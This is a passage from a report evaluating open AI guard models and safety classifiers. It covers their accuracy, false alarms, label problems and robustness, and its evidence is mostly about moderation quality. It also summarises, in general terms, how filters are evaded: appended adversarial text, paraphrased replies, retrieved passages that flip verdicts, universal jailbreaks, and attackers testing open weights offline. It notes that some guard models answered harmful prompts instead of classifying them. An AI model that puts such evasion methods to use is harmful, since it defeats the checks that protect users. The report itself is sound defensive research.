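They consider the trade worthwhile for products where safety is critical, but the counts behind these percentages make that hard to accept as a general rule. Qwen3Guard labelled about 30,200 items controversial, and roughly 53% of those were unsafe according to the test's labels, slightly below the 55% in the test as a whole. By the same labels, 89% of the items it called unsafe were unsafe, as were 26% of those it called safe. The controversial label therefore separates a middle group, but blocking the whole group means blocking almost one harmless item for every harmful one, even in a test where most items are harmful.

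Strict mode would produce many more false alarms for each extra harmful message caught in ordinary traffic. If these rates held for a service with 100,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, strict mode would catch about 370 more harmful messages than loose mode and wrongly flag about 38,700 more harmless ones. The noisy labels probably inflate the number of false alarms, but even a tenth as many would overwhelm a small team of moderators.

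Loose mode also makes the comparison with the lowest-ranked models fairer, because the false positive rates are closer. In this mode, Qwen3Guard catches 47% of unsafe items and flags 7% of safe ones. At the same false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25%, while Llama Guard 4 catches 33% at a higher rate of 11%. Qwen3Guard therefore agrees with these labels better than both models, whichever mode the deployer picks. This result is sounder than its first place in the ranking, though it still depends on the labels and the unpublished prompts.

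One reason for the agreement may be that Qwen3Guard's policy resembles the test's categories. The policy's category of unethical acts includes offensive language, insults, harassment and threats.

The Qwen team's own results benefit from the choice of mode in another way, because the technical report takes the better mode's score on each public test set and averages those scores. By this method, the 8-billion-parameter model gets an average F1 of 90.0% on English prompts, ahead of every competitor listed. With the mode fixed, it averages 86.2% in strict mode and 86.3% in loose mode, both slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, the multilingual model built on WildGuard's data.

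The Qwen team has a reasonable argument for offering two modes. On Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, strict mode scores 91.4% and loose mode 76.0%. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, strict mode scores 68.8% and loose mode 81.3%. A deployer who knows how strict the product should be can choose accordingly, but has to choose before seeing the answers. The mode may also be set by a software default. *qwen3 guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes a wrapper in which controversial content passes only when the deployer turns off the "strict" setting.

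### A test built on written policies

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) based their *POLY-GUARD* dataset on official policies and used no toxicity scores. The dataset is unrelated to the PolyGuard model. They gathered more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including social media, finance, law, education and cybersecurity, and used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules. Less restricted language models then wrote content that broke a given rule, and a model edited each example as little as possible to make it harmless. The dataset has more than 100,000 items, evenly divided between safe and unsafe. The safe items are deliberately hard to classify because each keeps most of the wording of a violation.

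Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models, including several commercial services. The table gives the recall of five open models in five areas. The Granite Guardian version here is older and smaller than the one in the fourteen-model test.

| Model | Online communities | EU data protection law | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88% | 90% | 77% | 50% | 86% |
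| MD-Judge 2 | 81% | 85% | 63% | 45% | 90% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 87% | 88% | 86% | 55% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60% | 3% | 61% | 29% | 76% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 3% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% |

The broad order is the same in Kang and colleagues' test, where WildGuard, MD-Judge and Granite Guardian again detect more harmful content than Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also found Llama Guard permissive, with its versions passing 97–99% of harmless prompts but catching at most 22% of harmful ones. Kang and colleagues didn't test Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, so their results can't confirm the first and thirteenth places.

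Performance also varies widely by subject in both tests. On rules from Instagram, the 19 models averaged an F1 of 71.5% for hate speech and 27.3% for misrepresenting one's identity. Llama Guard 4 does well on cybersecurity but finds almost no breaches of data protection law, a subject its hazard list barely covers. Both tests score models against policies that their developers may never have adopted. But the 19-model test uses published policies, so a deployer can check whether they resemble the rules its product needs.

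The finding on size has weaker support. Kang and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 beat the 8-billion one, with an average F1 of 48.5% against 42.3%. But half the test items are unsafe, and the smaller model's recall is close to 50% in every domain, while its F1 scores imply a precision of 48–50%. It therefore did about as well as random guessing. The larger model misses many unsafe items in some domains, which lowers its F1, but in cybersecurity it has a recall of 70% and an implied precision of about 98%. IBM's models are a better example of a smaller model beating a larger one, since the 3-billion version slightly outscored the 5-billion one and its results were better than chance.

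The three Qwen models show the effect of size more clearly because they share a policy and training data. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the average F1 on English prompts from 88.1% to 90.0%, with the better mode chosen each time. Size seems to help a little, but to matter much less than the choice of policy.

The two tests differ on whether guard models more often miss unsafe content or flag safe content. Kang and colleagues found that guard models tend to avoid false alarms but miss more violations as a result. On social media, average precision was 70% and average recall 48%. In the fourteen-model test, nine models had a higher miss rate than false positive rate, but the top four had a higher false positive rate. ShieldGemma's main type of error depended on the test. It missed 55% of unsafe items and flagged only 12% of safe ones in the fourteen-model comparison, whereas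 Wu and colleagues found that the ShieldGemma models blocked far too much safe content and missed much less.

High recall in the policy-based test also came with false positives. In online communities, WildGuard's scores imply that it flagged about 49% of the harmless items, and Granite Guardian 3B about 59%. In finance, WildGuard flagged about 1%. WildGuard would therefore be nearly unusable on the near-violations from online communities but excellent on those from finance.

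Kang and colleagues also appended adversarial text to violations that five leading models had all caught. The attacks got past WildGuard 20% of the time and past the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 93% of the time. That difference would have been hard to predict from the two models' ordinary scores.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Neither test measures how often a guard model would wrongly flag ordinary users' requests. The safe items in one are web fragments, and those in the other are edited versions of violating texts. Other tests, including XSTest and OR-Bench, measure this with harmless prompts that a crude filter might block. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a computer process. That paper's own guard model wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

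*HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.2%) and 11 of 805 everyday instructions from another collection (1.4%). Two other detectors in the same test rejected almost nothing, which the paper attributes to their more permissive rules, so a low rejection rate alone does not show that a detector is good.

Other models do considerably worse on such prompts. *PGuard* (2026) averaged results from XSTest and OR-Bench and found rates of 17.4% for NExT-Guard and 22.4% for SIREN. The best version of the paper's own model, also called PGuard, had a rate of 6.1%. On harmless text queries from real traffic, versions of PGuard flagged between 3.7% and 5.1%, and both versions of Qwen3Guard flagged more. Although a competitor made these measurements, they suggest that much of Qwen3Guard's 46% in the fourteen-model test comes from strict mode and from offensive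 fragments being labeled safe. Llama Guard's 2.2% is likewise far below the 11% that the fourteen-model test implies for Llama Guard 4.

### Using the tables to choose a model

Published comparisons are most useful for drawing up a shortlist. A deployer who needs to catch dangerous requests can reasonably rule out EthicalEye and MetaHateBERT, which missed most of them regardless of how the texts were labelled. Someone moderating insults might keep EthicalEye and drop Llama Guard. Results by category and source are more informative for shortlisting than the overall rank. Neither test covers the newest models, such as Shieldstral and PolicyLM.

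Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate would make the tables fairer. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, did this for a new open guard model from Reflection, setting each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. At default settings, the Reflection model and a general-purpose DeepSeek model had nearly the same F1 on requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. Under the 5% limit, the Reflection model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%. The DeepSeek model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold removes many correct flags along with the wrong ones. Reflection tested its own model on its own data, but the method is sound and any deployer can use it.

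No public table can show whether a model's labels match a particular policy. Ovalle and colleagues used two language models to check ten public test sets against Reflection's policy, and both flagged 16% of the labels on requests as conflicting with it. A deployer with different rules would find different conflicts. A lead of two or three points between models means very little when this many labels are in dispute.

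Models that read the deployer's own policy remove part of this mismatch, but they don't always apply the policy correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could identify which rules had been broken in conversations, given written policies of about 20 rules each. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. That fell to 35.3% when the policy included exceptions and conditions, such as a ban that an emergency lifts, and to 12.9% when it also used invented concepts, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm. A deployer who needs only a verdict of allowed or violating would see fewer errors, because the test demands getting every rule right. Still, a policy with many exceptions needs test cases for each one.

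The false positive rate is the easier one to measure on a deployer's own traffic. If about 1% of messages are harmful, nearly all flags beyond 1% of messages must be false positives. A deployer could therefore run the candidate models on a day's messages, without acting on the results, and detect a false positive rate of 46%, or even 7%, without labelling any messages.

Recall takes more work to measure. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about 100 harmful ones, and a recall of 80% measured on those 100 would have a margin of error of about eight points. Adding messages that users reported gives more harmful examples for less labelling, but the reports miss whatever users didn't notice or chose not to report.

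## Ten guard models tested on familiar and new prompts

A guard model's recall may fall if people start wording harmful requests differently. Tests record a miss when wording or presentation gets violating content past a model. In November 2025, Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compares the models' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections with their accuracy on 145 new ones.

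Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Accuracy fell by just 6.5 points for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B. Young suggested that the models had adapted too closely to public test sets, perhaps because developers had trained on them, but acknowledged that the results can't prove that any developer did so. Young argued that deployers should judge a model mainly by how well it generalises.

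### How much of the drop comes from the mix

Accuracy counts harmful and harmless prompts together, and the two sets contain them in very different proportions. By Young's category counts, the public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 and 10. A model that labeled every prompt harmless would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points, even though it had learned nothing from either set.

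Comparing recall on the harmful prompts alone removes this effect. Young doesn't publish recall for each set, but the published totals limit it to a narrow range. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Only 10 of the 145 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29–36%. The last two columns below were calculated the same way.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
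|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop, since its recall also fell by more than 50 points. The mix can explain all of Llama Guard 3-8B's drop, because that model allowed 97% of harmless prompts and caught about a fifth of harmful ones in both sets. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 behaved differently from Meta's larger models, allowing only 64% of harmless prompts and catching 58% of harmful ones.

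Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had a small gap between familiar and new prompts because it was mediocre on both. It caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard but failed to clear 34% of the harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard.

### Whether the models had learned the tests

Qwen3Guard may have done worse on the new prompts because it had learned the public ones, or because the new ones were harder or followed a different policy. Young's examples of the new prompts include one about a customer who wants a refund after the return period and one asking which household chemicals people should never mix. Both count as harmful under Young's categories but not under the usual hazard lists, so a guard model that marks them safe may be following its own policy. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but Alibaba might have labelled them differently.

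The public prompts also varied in difficulty. The ten models' average error rate was 9–28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard test, but 55–57% on two other public collections of attack prompts. This suggests that publication alone doesn't make prompts easy.

Some of those errors may come from the labels. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) drew on the same research collection as Young's largest group of harmful prompts and found the collection's labels inaccurate. While preparing their data, they also had to add harmful requests to attack prompts that contained none. Llama Guard's hazard list has no category for attack prompts without a harmful request, which may partly explain the model's low recall.

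To separate these causes, a test would pair each public prompt with a new one on the same subject and of similar difficulty. The researchers would label both under the guard model's own policy, include as many harmless pairs as harmful ones, and report recall and the false positive rate separately. Lower recall on the new prompts in these pairs would suggest that familiarity with the public prompts was the cause. If recall held steady, the content of Young's new prompts would be the likelier cause. The test would also need more prompts, because a sample of 145 has a margin of error of about eight points.

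Researchers can also search a model's training data for the test prompts. Anyone can do this for WildGuard, whose training data is public, but not for Qwen3Guard. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) searched their own guard model's training data and found that it overlapped with 21.3% of the prompts in one public test. The model's F1 stayed at 82.3% after they removed the 199 exact matches, so overlap doesn't always inflate a score.

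The same developers set aside 156 Russian dialogues before they began and tested the finished model on them once. The model flagged 56% of the safe replies, compared with 4% in a test set they had used repeatedly during development. The reserved replies were unusual, so their difficulty may again explain part of the difference. A prompt-injection detector, since abandoned, scored a perfect F1 on one test and zero on another. *GuardNet* (2026) infers memorisation from this drop, but the second test seems to contain plain harmful requests, which the detector wasn't built to find.

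### Answers without a verdict

Two models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young calls this especially dangerous because the filter itself writes harmful text. Users would see that text only if the product displays the guard model's output instead of just reading the label.

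Missing verdicts are a more practical problem. By Young's count, Granite Guardian 3.2-5B caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and explicitly passed 12.5%. For the remaining 38% or so, Young's software apparently found no verdict it could read. A product that blocked prompts without a clear verdict would therefore have stopped about 87% of the harmful prompts and 34% of the harmless ones. A product that let them through would have stopped 50% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. Deployers have to make this choice in the surrounding software, and here it matters more than the choice between many of the models.

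### Small changes of wording and context

Young also tested five of the models with seven templates, the fixed instructions around each message. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by 1.0 point and ShieldGemma-2B's by 20.7 points, from 48.6% to 69.3%. ShieldGemma's own template gave 63.2%, so deployers who followed Google's format would not have got the best result. Qwen3Guard had both the smallest variation between templates and the largest drop on new prompts, which counts against Young's suggestion that a model whose accuracy is steady across templates may also generalise well.

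General-purpose models can be even more sensitive when they act as moderators. *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions. This cut the false positive rate of Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest from 97% to 33%.

Rewording a reply can also change a guard model's verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a small language model paraphrase AI replies and compared the verdicts of six open guard models. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but scored another polite refusal at 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Among replies that a model had confidently called unsafe, 36–75% had at least one paraphrase that it called safe. Among replies it had confidently called safe, less than 1% flipped. The high figures probably rest on few replies, since several are round numbers such as 50% and 75%. The same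 small model also checked whether each paraphrase kept its meaning, so some paraphrases may have softened the original.

Pinneri and Louizos, who work at Qualcomm, then used the open weights to try to fix this by training each model to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. Using the average score as the target made the models more consistent, but partly by shifting all scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. They therefore chose a target that was usually closer to the unsafe end of the scores. This reduced the average flip rate of Llama Guard 3-8B from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised its accuracy on a standard test by two points, without new human labels. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar writing styles, where Llama Guard's flip rate fell for replies confidently rated unsafe but rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for those confidently rated safe.

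Verdicts can also change when the request stays the same. Many products look up documents and add them to the user's question before the main model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries. They tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models instructed to act as guards.

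On average, the passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of the queries, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the models judged replies, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of these by hand and found that 64% had changed for the worse. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on queries, changing 24% of its verdicts. About 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, which implies that its miss rate rose by about 19 points.

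Harmless queries showed the opposite effect. About 14% of verdicts changed, and two thirds of those changes corrected false alarms. Ordinary encyclopedia text seems to push verdicts towards "safe" whatever the user asked. A single passage was enough to change many verdicts, and further passages added little.

She and her colleagues tried two remedies. For the larger OpenAI model, more reasoning reduced the changes by only 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on replies. Telling the models to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five models judging queries, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. A deployer can avoid the problem on queries by running the guard model before the product adds the documents, but the documents would then need a separate check for harmful instructions.

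### Clean and altered requests in Russian

Oblakov and colleagues tested 15 guard models on Russian requests, first unaltered and then with eight kinds of changes to the surface of the text that kept its meaning. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Miss rate, clean | Miss rate, altered | False positives, clean | False positives, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
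| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Shieldstral | 13% | 24% | 4% | 8% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 26% | 39% | 4% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Llama Guard 4's miss rate falls by more than half on altered text, but its false positive rate more than triples, which suggests that it flags text because it looks odd. Both miss rates come from the same 345 harmful requests, before and after alteration. The false positive rates are less comparable, because the altered requests come from 450 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, while the clean column covers 4,234 harmless requests of all kinds. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of those 450 in their original form.

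HiveTraceLab, the company that makes HiveTraceGuard-Pro, ran this comparison on a test set that it wrote and used during development. It also trained its model on five of the eight alterations, so the model's low miss rates are unsurprising. Oblakov and colleagues disclose this, and report that their model falls from third to fifth of 35 when they count only public tests. The order of the other models is more informative, because HiveTraceLab had less reason to favour one competitor over another. However, Meta doesn't list Russian among the languages Llama Guard supports. These figures are also more useful to a Russian forum than to a Spanish one.

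### Detectors that nobody retrains

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a detector becomes outdated, using 3,900 attack prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of prompts and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The researchers then retrained a detector every week using new messages that it had labelled itself. They added these messages to the existing training data as if the labels were correct. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, this cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% without any human labels after the first month.

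The method works because most new attacks in the data resembled earlier ones. It fails on a completely new kind of attack, which the detector labels as harmless and then learns to let through. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and simulated part of the timeline from votes on a website. Attackers who study a particular guard model could make it obsolete sooner.

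Weekly retraining also requires a steady supply of recent messages. A company that hosts its own filter has them, but the publisher of an open guard model doesn't. A small deployer may have the messages but no one to retrain the model.

### What open weights give each side

Open weights let researchers test a guard model as much as they like. Young left out commercial filters from OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies' terms of service restrict adversarial testing. François and colleagues add that some closed services return no probability scores, so outsiders can't compare their performance at different thresholds. Pinneri and Louizos needed access to the weights to attempt their repair.

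Attackers have the same freedom, so they can test prompts unseen on a private copy and send the product only one that worked. Deployers can make this testing less reliable by retraining their copy or adding a second filter, though few small deployers are likely to do either. An attacker who finds a weakness in one copy can also use it against every other deployer who runs the same version.

Defenders of openness reply that attackers probe closed filters too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests on leading AI systems, including closed ones. The institute found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. Secrecy therefore didn't keep outside testers from bypassing the safeguards, and the testers found faults that the companies could then fix.

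Closed systems became harder to attack. Experts needed 10 minutes to find such an attack on one leading system, and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The institute saw less progress with open-weight systems, whose developers can't patch copies that other people host. But part of its concern doesn't apply to guard models. A person who runs an open chatbot at home can switch off its filter, while an attacker has no such control over a guard model on a deployer's server.

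The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into building and testing them, so it is hard to credit secrecy for the improvement. But a company that hosts its own filter can fix it for every customer at once. Young told organisations that deploy the ten guard models about the results before publication, but any fix would have to be applied to each copy separately.

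## LionGuard, a government agency's model for local languages

A guard model can miss even an undisguised harmful message if the message's language or dialect was missing from the training data. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services for the state, met this problem with Singlish, an English-based creole that borrows from Malay, Tamil and Chinese languages such as Mandarin and Hokkien. GovTech published a classifier called LionGuard in July 2024. LionGuard 2 followed a year later and also covers Chinese, Malay and, in part, Tamil.

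### What general models misread

People on Singaporean forums use "ceca", the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, as a slur for Indian nationals (Foo and Khoo, 2024, *LionGuard*). In the comments Foo and Khoo examined, OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective API and the first Llama Guard misjudged such slang but did better with plain English insults such as "scum".

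Local idiom also causes false alarms. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Localization* that most guard models treat "jump down MRT track" as a serious self-harm risk, although Singaporeans use the phrase, which refers to their metro, to express frustration. Yet the labelling instructions for the researchers' own test set give a sentence containing that phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts, so a guard model that correctly treated the sentence as harmless would probably be marked wrong.

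### From forum comments to a small classifier

To build the first LionGuard, Foo and Khoo collected 8.9 million comments from three Reddit communities and HardwareZone, a Singaporean forum notorious for abuse. They took 69,000 from threads likely to contain unsafe comments and 69,000 at random from the rest. Language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google labelled each comment, using instructions that included a glossary of local slang. Foo and Khoo trained the safe-or-unsafe classifier only on the 72% of comments on which all three models agreed.

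Foo and Khoo compared these labels with human judgments. They had 95 residents label 11,997 comments, with three residents per comment, and all three agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" only 52.9% of the time. When the residents agreed with one another and the models did too, the residents' label matched the models' label 94.1% of the time. That figure covers only 3,332 comments, so it is weak evidence about the disputed ones. Only 5% of the residents were Malay and 3% Indian, well below these groups' shares of the population, although many of the slurs target them.

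*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier with two parts. The first is an embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which converts text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. The second is a small neural network that turns these numbers into scores. The network has 850,000 parameters and takes up 3.2 megabytes, and GovTech can retrain it in under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

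It scores six categories, four of which have two levels of severity.

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Discriminatory remarks | Calls for action or violence against a group |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for minors | Explicit |
| Self-harm | Suicidal thoughts or encouragement | Acts or attempts |
| Misconduct | Socially unacceptable | Illegal |
| Insults | No levels | No levels |
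| Physical violence | No levels | No levels |

For a category with levels, the network outputs two probabilities:

$$p_1 = P(\text{level 1 or 2}), \qquad p_2 = P(\text{level 2}), \qquad 0 \le p_2 \le p_1 \le 1.$$

The constraint exists because a text that reaches level 2 has also reached level 1. A deployer could block a comment when $p_2$ is high and send it to a moderator when only $p_1$ is high. A separate output gives a single safe-or-unsafe score.

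The training set for version 2 contains 26,207 texts, 78% of them local forum comments. To choose which models would label the texts, the researchers compared six language models with six people on 50 examples and picked the three that matched the people best. They again discarded texts on which the three models disagreed.

LionGuard 2's training set has no texts wholly in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, so the classifier relies on its embedding model to represent similar meanings similarly across languages. Tan and colleagues tried adding machine translations of the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil, but this cut F1 on a Tamil test from 50.9% to 23.1%. They suspect the translating model lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context. Training on genuine local text helped far more than anything else they tried. With the same design, training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1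 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English datasets alone.

### Open weights that need a closed service

GovTech published the weights of the small network and the 2,098 training texts that a language model had rewritten from forum comments as chatbot requests. It keeps the rest of the training data private because of copyright and user privacy. The embedding model belongs to OpenAI, so anyone who runs LionGuard 2 has to send OpenAI every text they check. If OpenAI retired that model, the published weights would become useless, because another model would represent the same text with different numbers.

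GovTech's demonstration page, *LionGuard*, offers two alternatives. Version 2.1 uses a Google embedding service, so deployers still depend on an outside provider. LionGuard 2 Lite uses EmbeddingGemma, an open-weight Google model that deployers can run themselves. Using an open model may reduce accuracy. The best one that Tan and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 61.4% on Singlish, compared with 88.1% for OpenAI's embedding model, but they did not test EmbeddingGemma.

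GovTech could also have retrained an open guard model. In a pilot, Tan and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3-8B on Singlish data and got an F1 of 89.8%, four points above their own design at that stage. The retrained model needs no outside service, but training it took 16 hours on a specialised GPU, compared with one minute on a normal processor for their own design. GovTech chose its own design because updating it takes less time and computing power.

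### RabakBench

The Singlish scores come from RabakBench, a test set built by many of the same researchers and described by Chua and colleagues ("rabak" is local slang for "extreme"). The set has 1,341 Singlish texts, most of them taken from forums or adapted by language models from forum comments. The other 293 came from an automated attack in which one language model wrote texts meant to fool five existing guard models and another suggested improvements. A person removed the results that made no sense. GPT-4o mini then translated the whole set into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

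The table combines Tan and colleagues' F1 scores for LionGuard 2 with Chua and colleagues' scores for four other open models. The last row is calculated from the share of unsafe texts, 76.6%.

| Model | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1% | 87.8% | 78.4% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% |
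| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 73.8% |
| WildGuard | 78.9% | 68.8% | 39.0% | 2.3% |
| Flagging every text | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

At its release, LionGuard 2 led the commercial and open systems in its comparison by wide margins in Singlish, Chinese and Malay. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard appeared a few months later, and both beat it in Malay and Tamil. Their four-language averages, 82.3% and 81.7%, are slightly higher than LionGuard 2's 80.2%. gpt-oss-safeguard's performance depends heavily on its policy. It came thirteenth of fourteen in Harsh and colleagues' test, but Chua and colleagues gave it the definitions used in their test as its policy.

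These scores are hard to interpret because a filter that blocked everything (the last row) would outscore every model in the table except LionGuard 2 in Singlish and Chinese, where it would trail by less than two points. Qwen3Guard ran in its strict mode, which suits a test with so few safe texts. Neither paper gives false positive rates for RabakBench, so a deployer can't tell how many harmless Singlish messages these models would block.

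RabakBench also favours LionGuard 2 in two ways. The same three language models labelled both its training data and the test, so LionGuard 2 was trained to match the judgments of the models that labelled the test. And the automated attack targeted the first LionGuard, Llama Guard 3 and three commercial services, but not LionGuard 2. This probably exaggerates the improvement between the two LionGuard versions, from 58.4% to 88.1% in Singlish. On GovTech's internal test, the gain was smaller, from 53.7% to 77.0%.

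Low scores are easier to interpret, because F1 and the share of unsafe texts together set bounds on recall. WildGuard caught at least 65% of the unsafe texts in Singlish but no more than about 1.5% of the same texts in Tamil. Its developers had reported an average F1 of 86.1% on standard English tests. Poor translation can't explain the drop, since Qwen3Guard scored 83.3% on the same Tamil texts. A deployer who chose WildGuard for its English results would have almost no protection in Tamil.

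Llama Guard 4 did better in Tamil than in Singlish, although its recall was much lower outside English in Meta's own test. It may flag unfamiliar text more often, as it seemed to do with altered Russian, which raises F1 on a test where three-quarters of the examples are unsafe.

### Where LionGuard 2 fails

Tamil is LionGuard 2's clearest weakness. Its F1 of 66.6% implies that it missed between 35% and 50% of the unsafe Tamil texts. Native speakers rated the Tamil translations at only 2.49 out of 5, so some of those texts may no longer have been clearly harmful. But the model also did badly on Tamil that people had written themselves.

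For that test, native speakers wrote 391 difficult cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. LionGuard 2 correctly classified 85.5% of the Chinese cases and 79.5% of the Malay ones, the best results among six systems. In Tamil it got 40.7% right, compared with 57.4% for Llama Guard 4 and 66.7% for Microsoft's Azure service. Azure also scored higher than LionGuard 2 overall, with 72.6% against 70.6%. Flagging every case would have scored 79.0%, so this test has the same imbalance as RabakBench.

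LionGuard 2 is also much less reliable at identifying the kind of harm than at detecting it. On Singlish texts, its F1 was 77.2% for milder sexual content but 56.1% for insults and 40.0% for violence. In about 10% of cases, the overall score was in the unsafe range while every category score was below its threshold. Tan and colleagues accept this because the separate overall score improves F1, but a person whose message the system blocked this way could not learn which rule they had broken.

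### How GovTech drew up the categories

For the first version of LionGuard, Foo and Khoo combined the categories of OpenAI, Perspective API and Llama Guard with Singapore's codes of practice for internet content and online safety. LionGuard 2 uses a newer list of categories, which GovTech staff wrote for the agency's own needs. Tan and colleagues map these categories to those of other guard models, and say that developers can also map them to the MLCommons list.

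The first LionGuard's definition of "hateful" covered hate based on sexual orientation. LionGuard 2's definition covers eight traits, which GovTech took from the equality clause of Singapore's constitution and national guidelines on fair employment. Neither source lists sexuality, so the labelling instructions class abuse of gay people as an insult. LionGuard 2 should still mark such abuse as unsafe, but a deployer who blocks hateful content and allows insults would now let it through.

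Some definitions are also very broad. Level 1 sexual content includes factual sex education, which the first version exempted, so a public health chatbot that used the unadjusted overall verdict might refuse to explain how condoms work. A complaint about a long queue counts as misconduct if it contains a swear word.

### Use and upkeep inside government

GovTech runs LionGuard 2 on AI Guardian, its platform for testing and protecting government AI applications. According to GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?*, AI Guardian includes Sentinel, a tool that supplies safeguards to those applications. These include LionGuard and checks for prompt injection and leaks of personal data. GovTech described Sentinel as a closed beta, available only to public officers and government applications. Tan and colleagues call the deployment large-scale but don't say how many applications use the model or how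 many messages it checks.

Outsiders can download the weights, but GovTech allows their use only for research and public-interest purposes. A commercial forum such as HardwareZone, whose users wrote many of the training comments, may therefore have no right to use the model. Recent demand looks small. GovTech's *LionGuard 2* collection page on Hugging Face listed fewer than 200 downloads over roughly one month for the three current versions combined.

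GovTech was most active just after each release. According to the change history in *lionguard-v1* (2024), GovTech corrected a file path in July 2024, added new model files and thresholds in early September, and returned to an earlier safe-or-unsafe model on 18 September. Anyone who downloaded the model between the two September changes probably still has the withdrawn version. LionGuard 2 came out in July 2025, and versions 2.1 and Lite followed by November. The collection page lists 18 November 2025 as the latest update for all three, so it shows no new weights in 2026.

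### The case for and against a state maintainer

GovTech knows the local languages and needs the model for its own services, so it has a reason to keep paying for upkeep even if nobody else uses it. It doesn't depend on sales or donations. It also collects new examples for improving the models by logging, in anonymised form, what visitors type on the demonstration page. Public funding doesn't guarantee upkeep, though. Tan and colleagues promise continued monitoring and invite feedback, but set no schedule for new versions.

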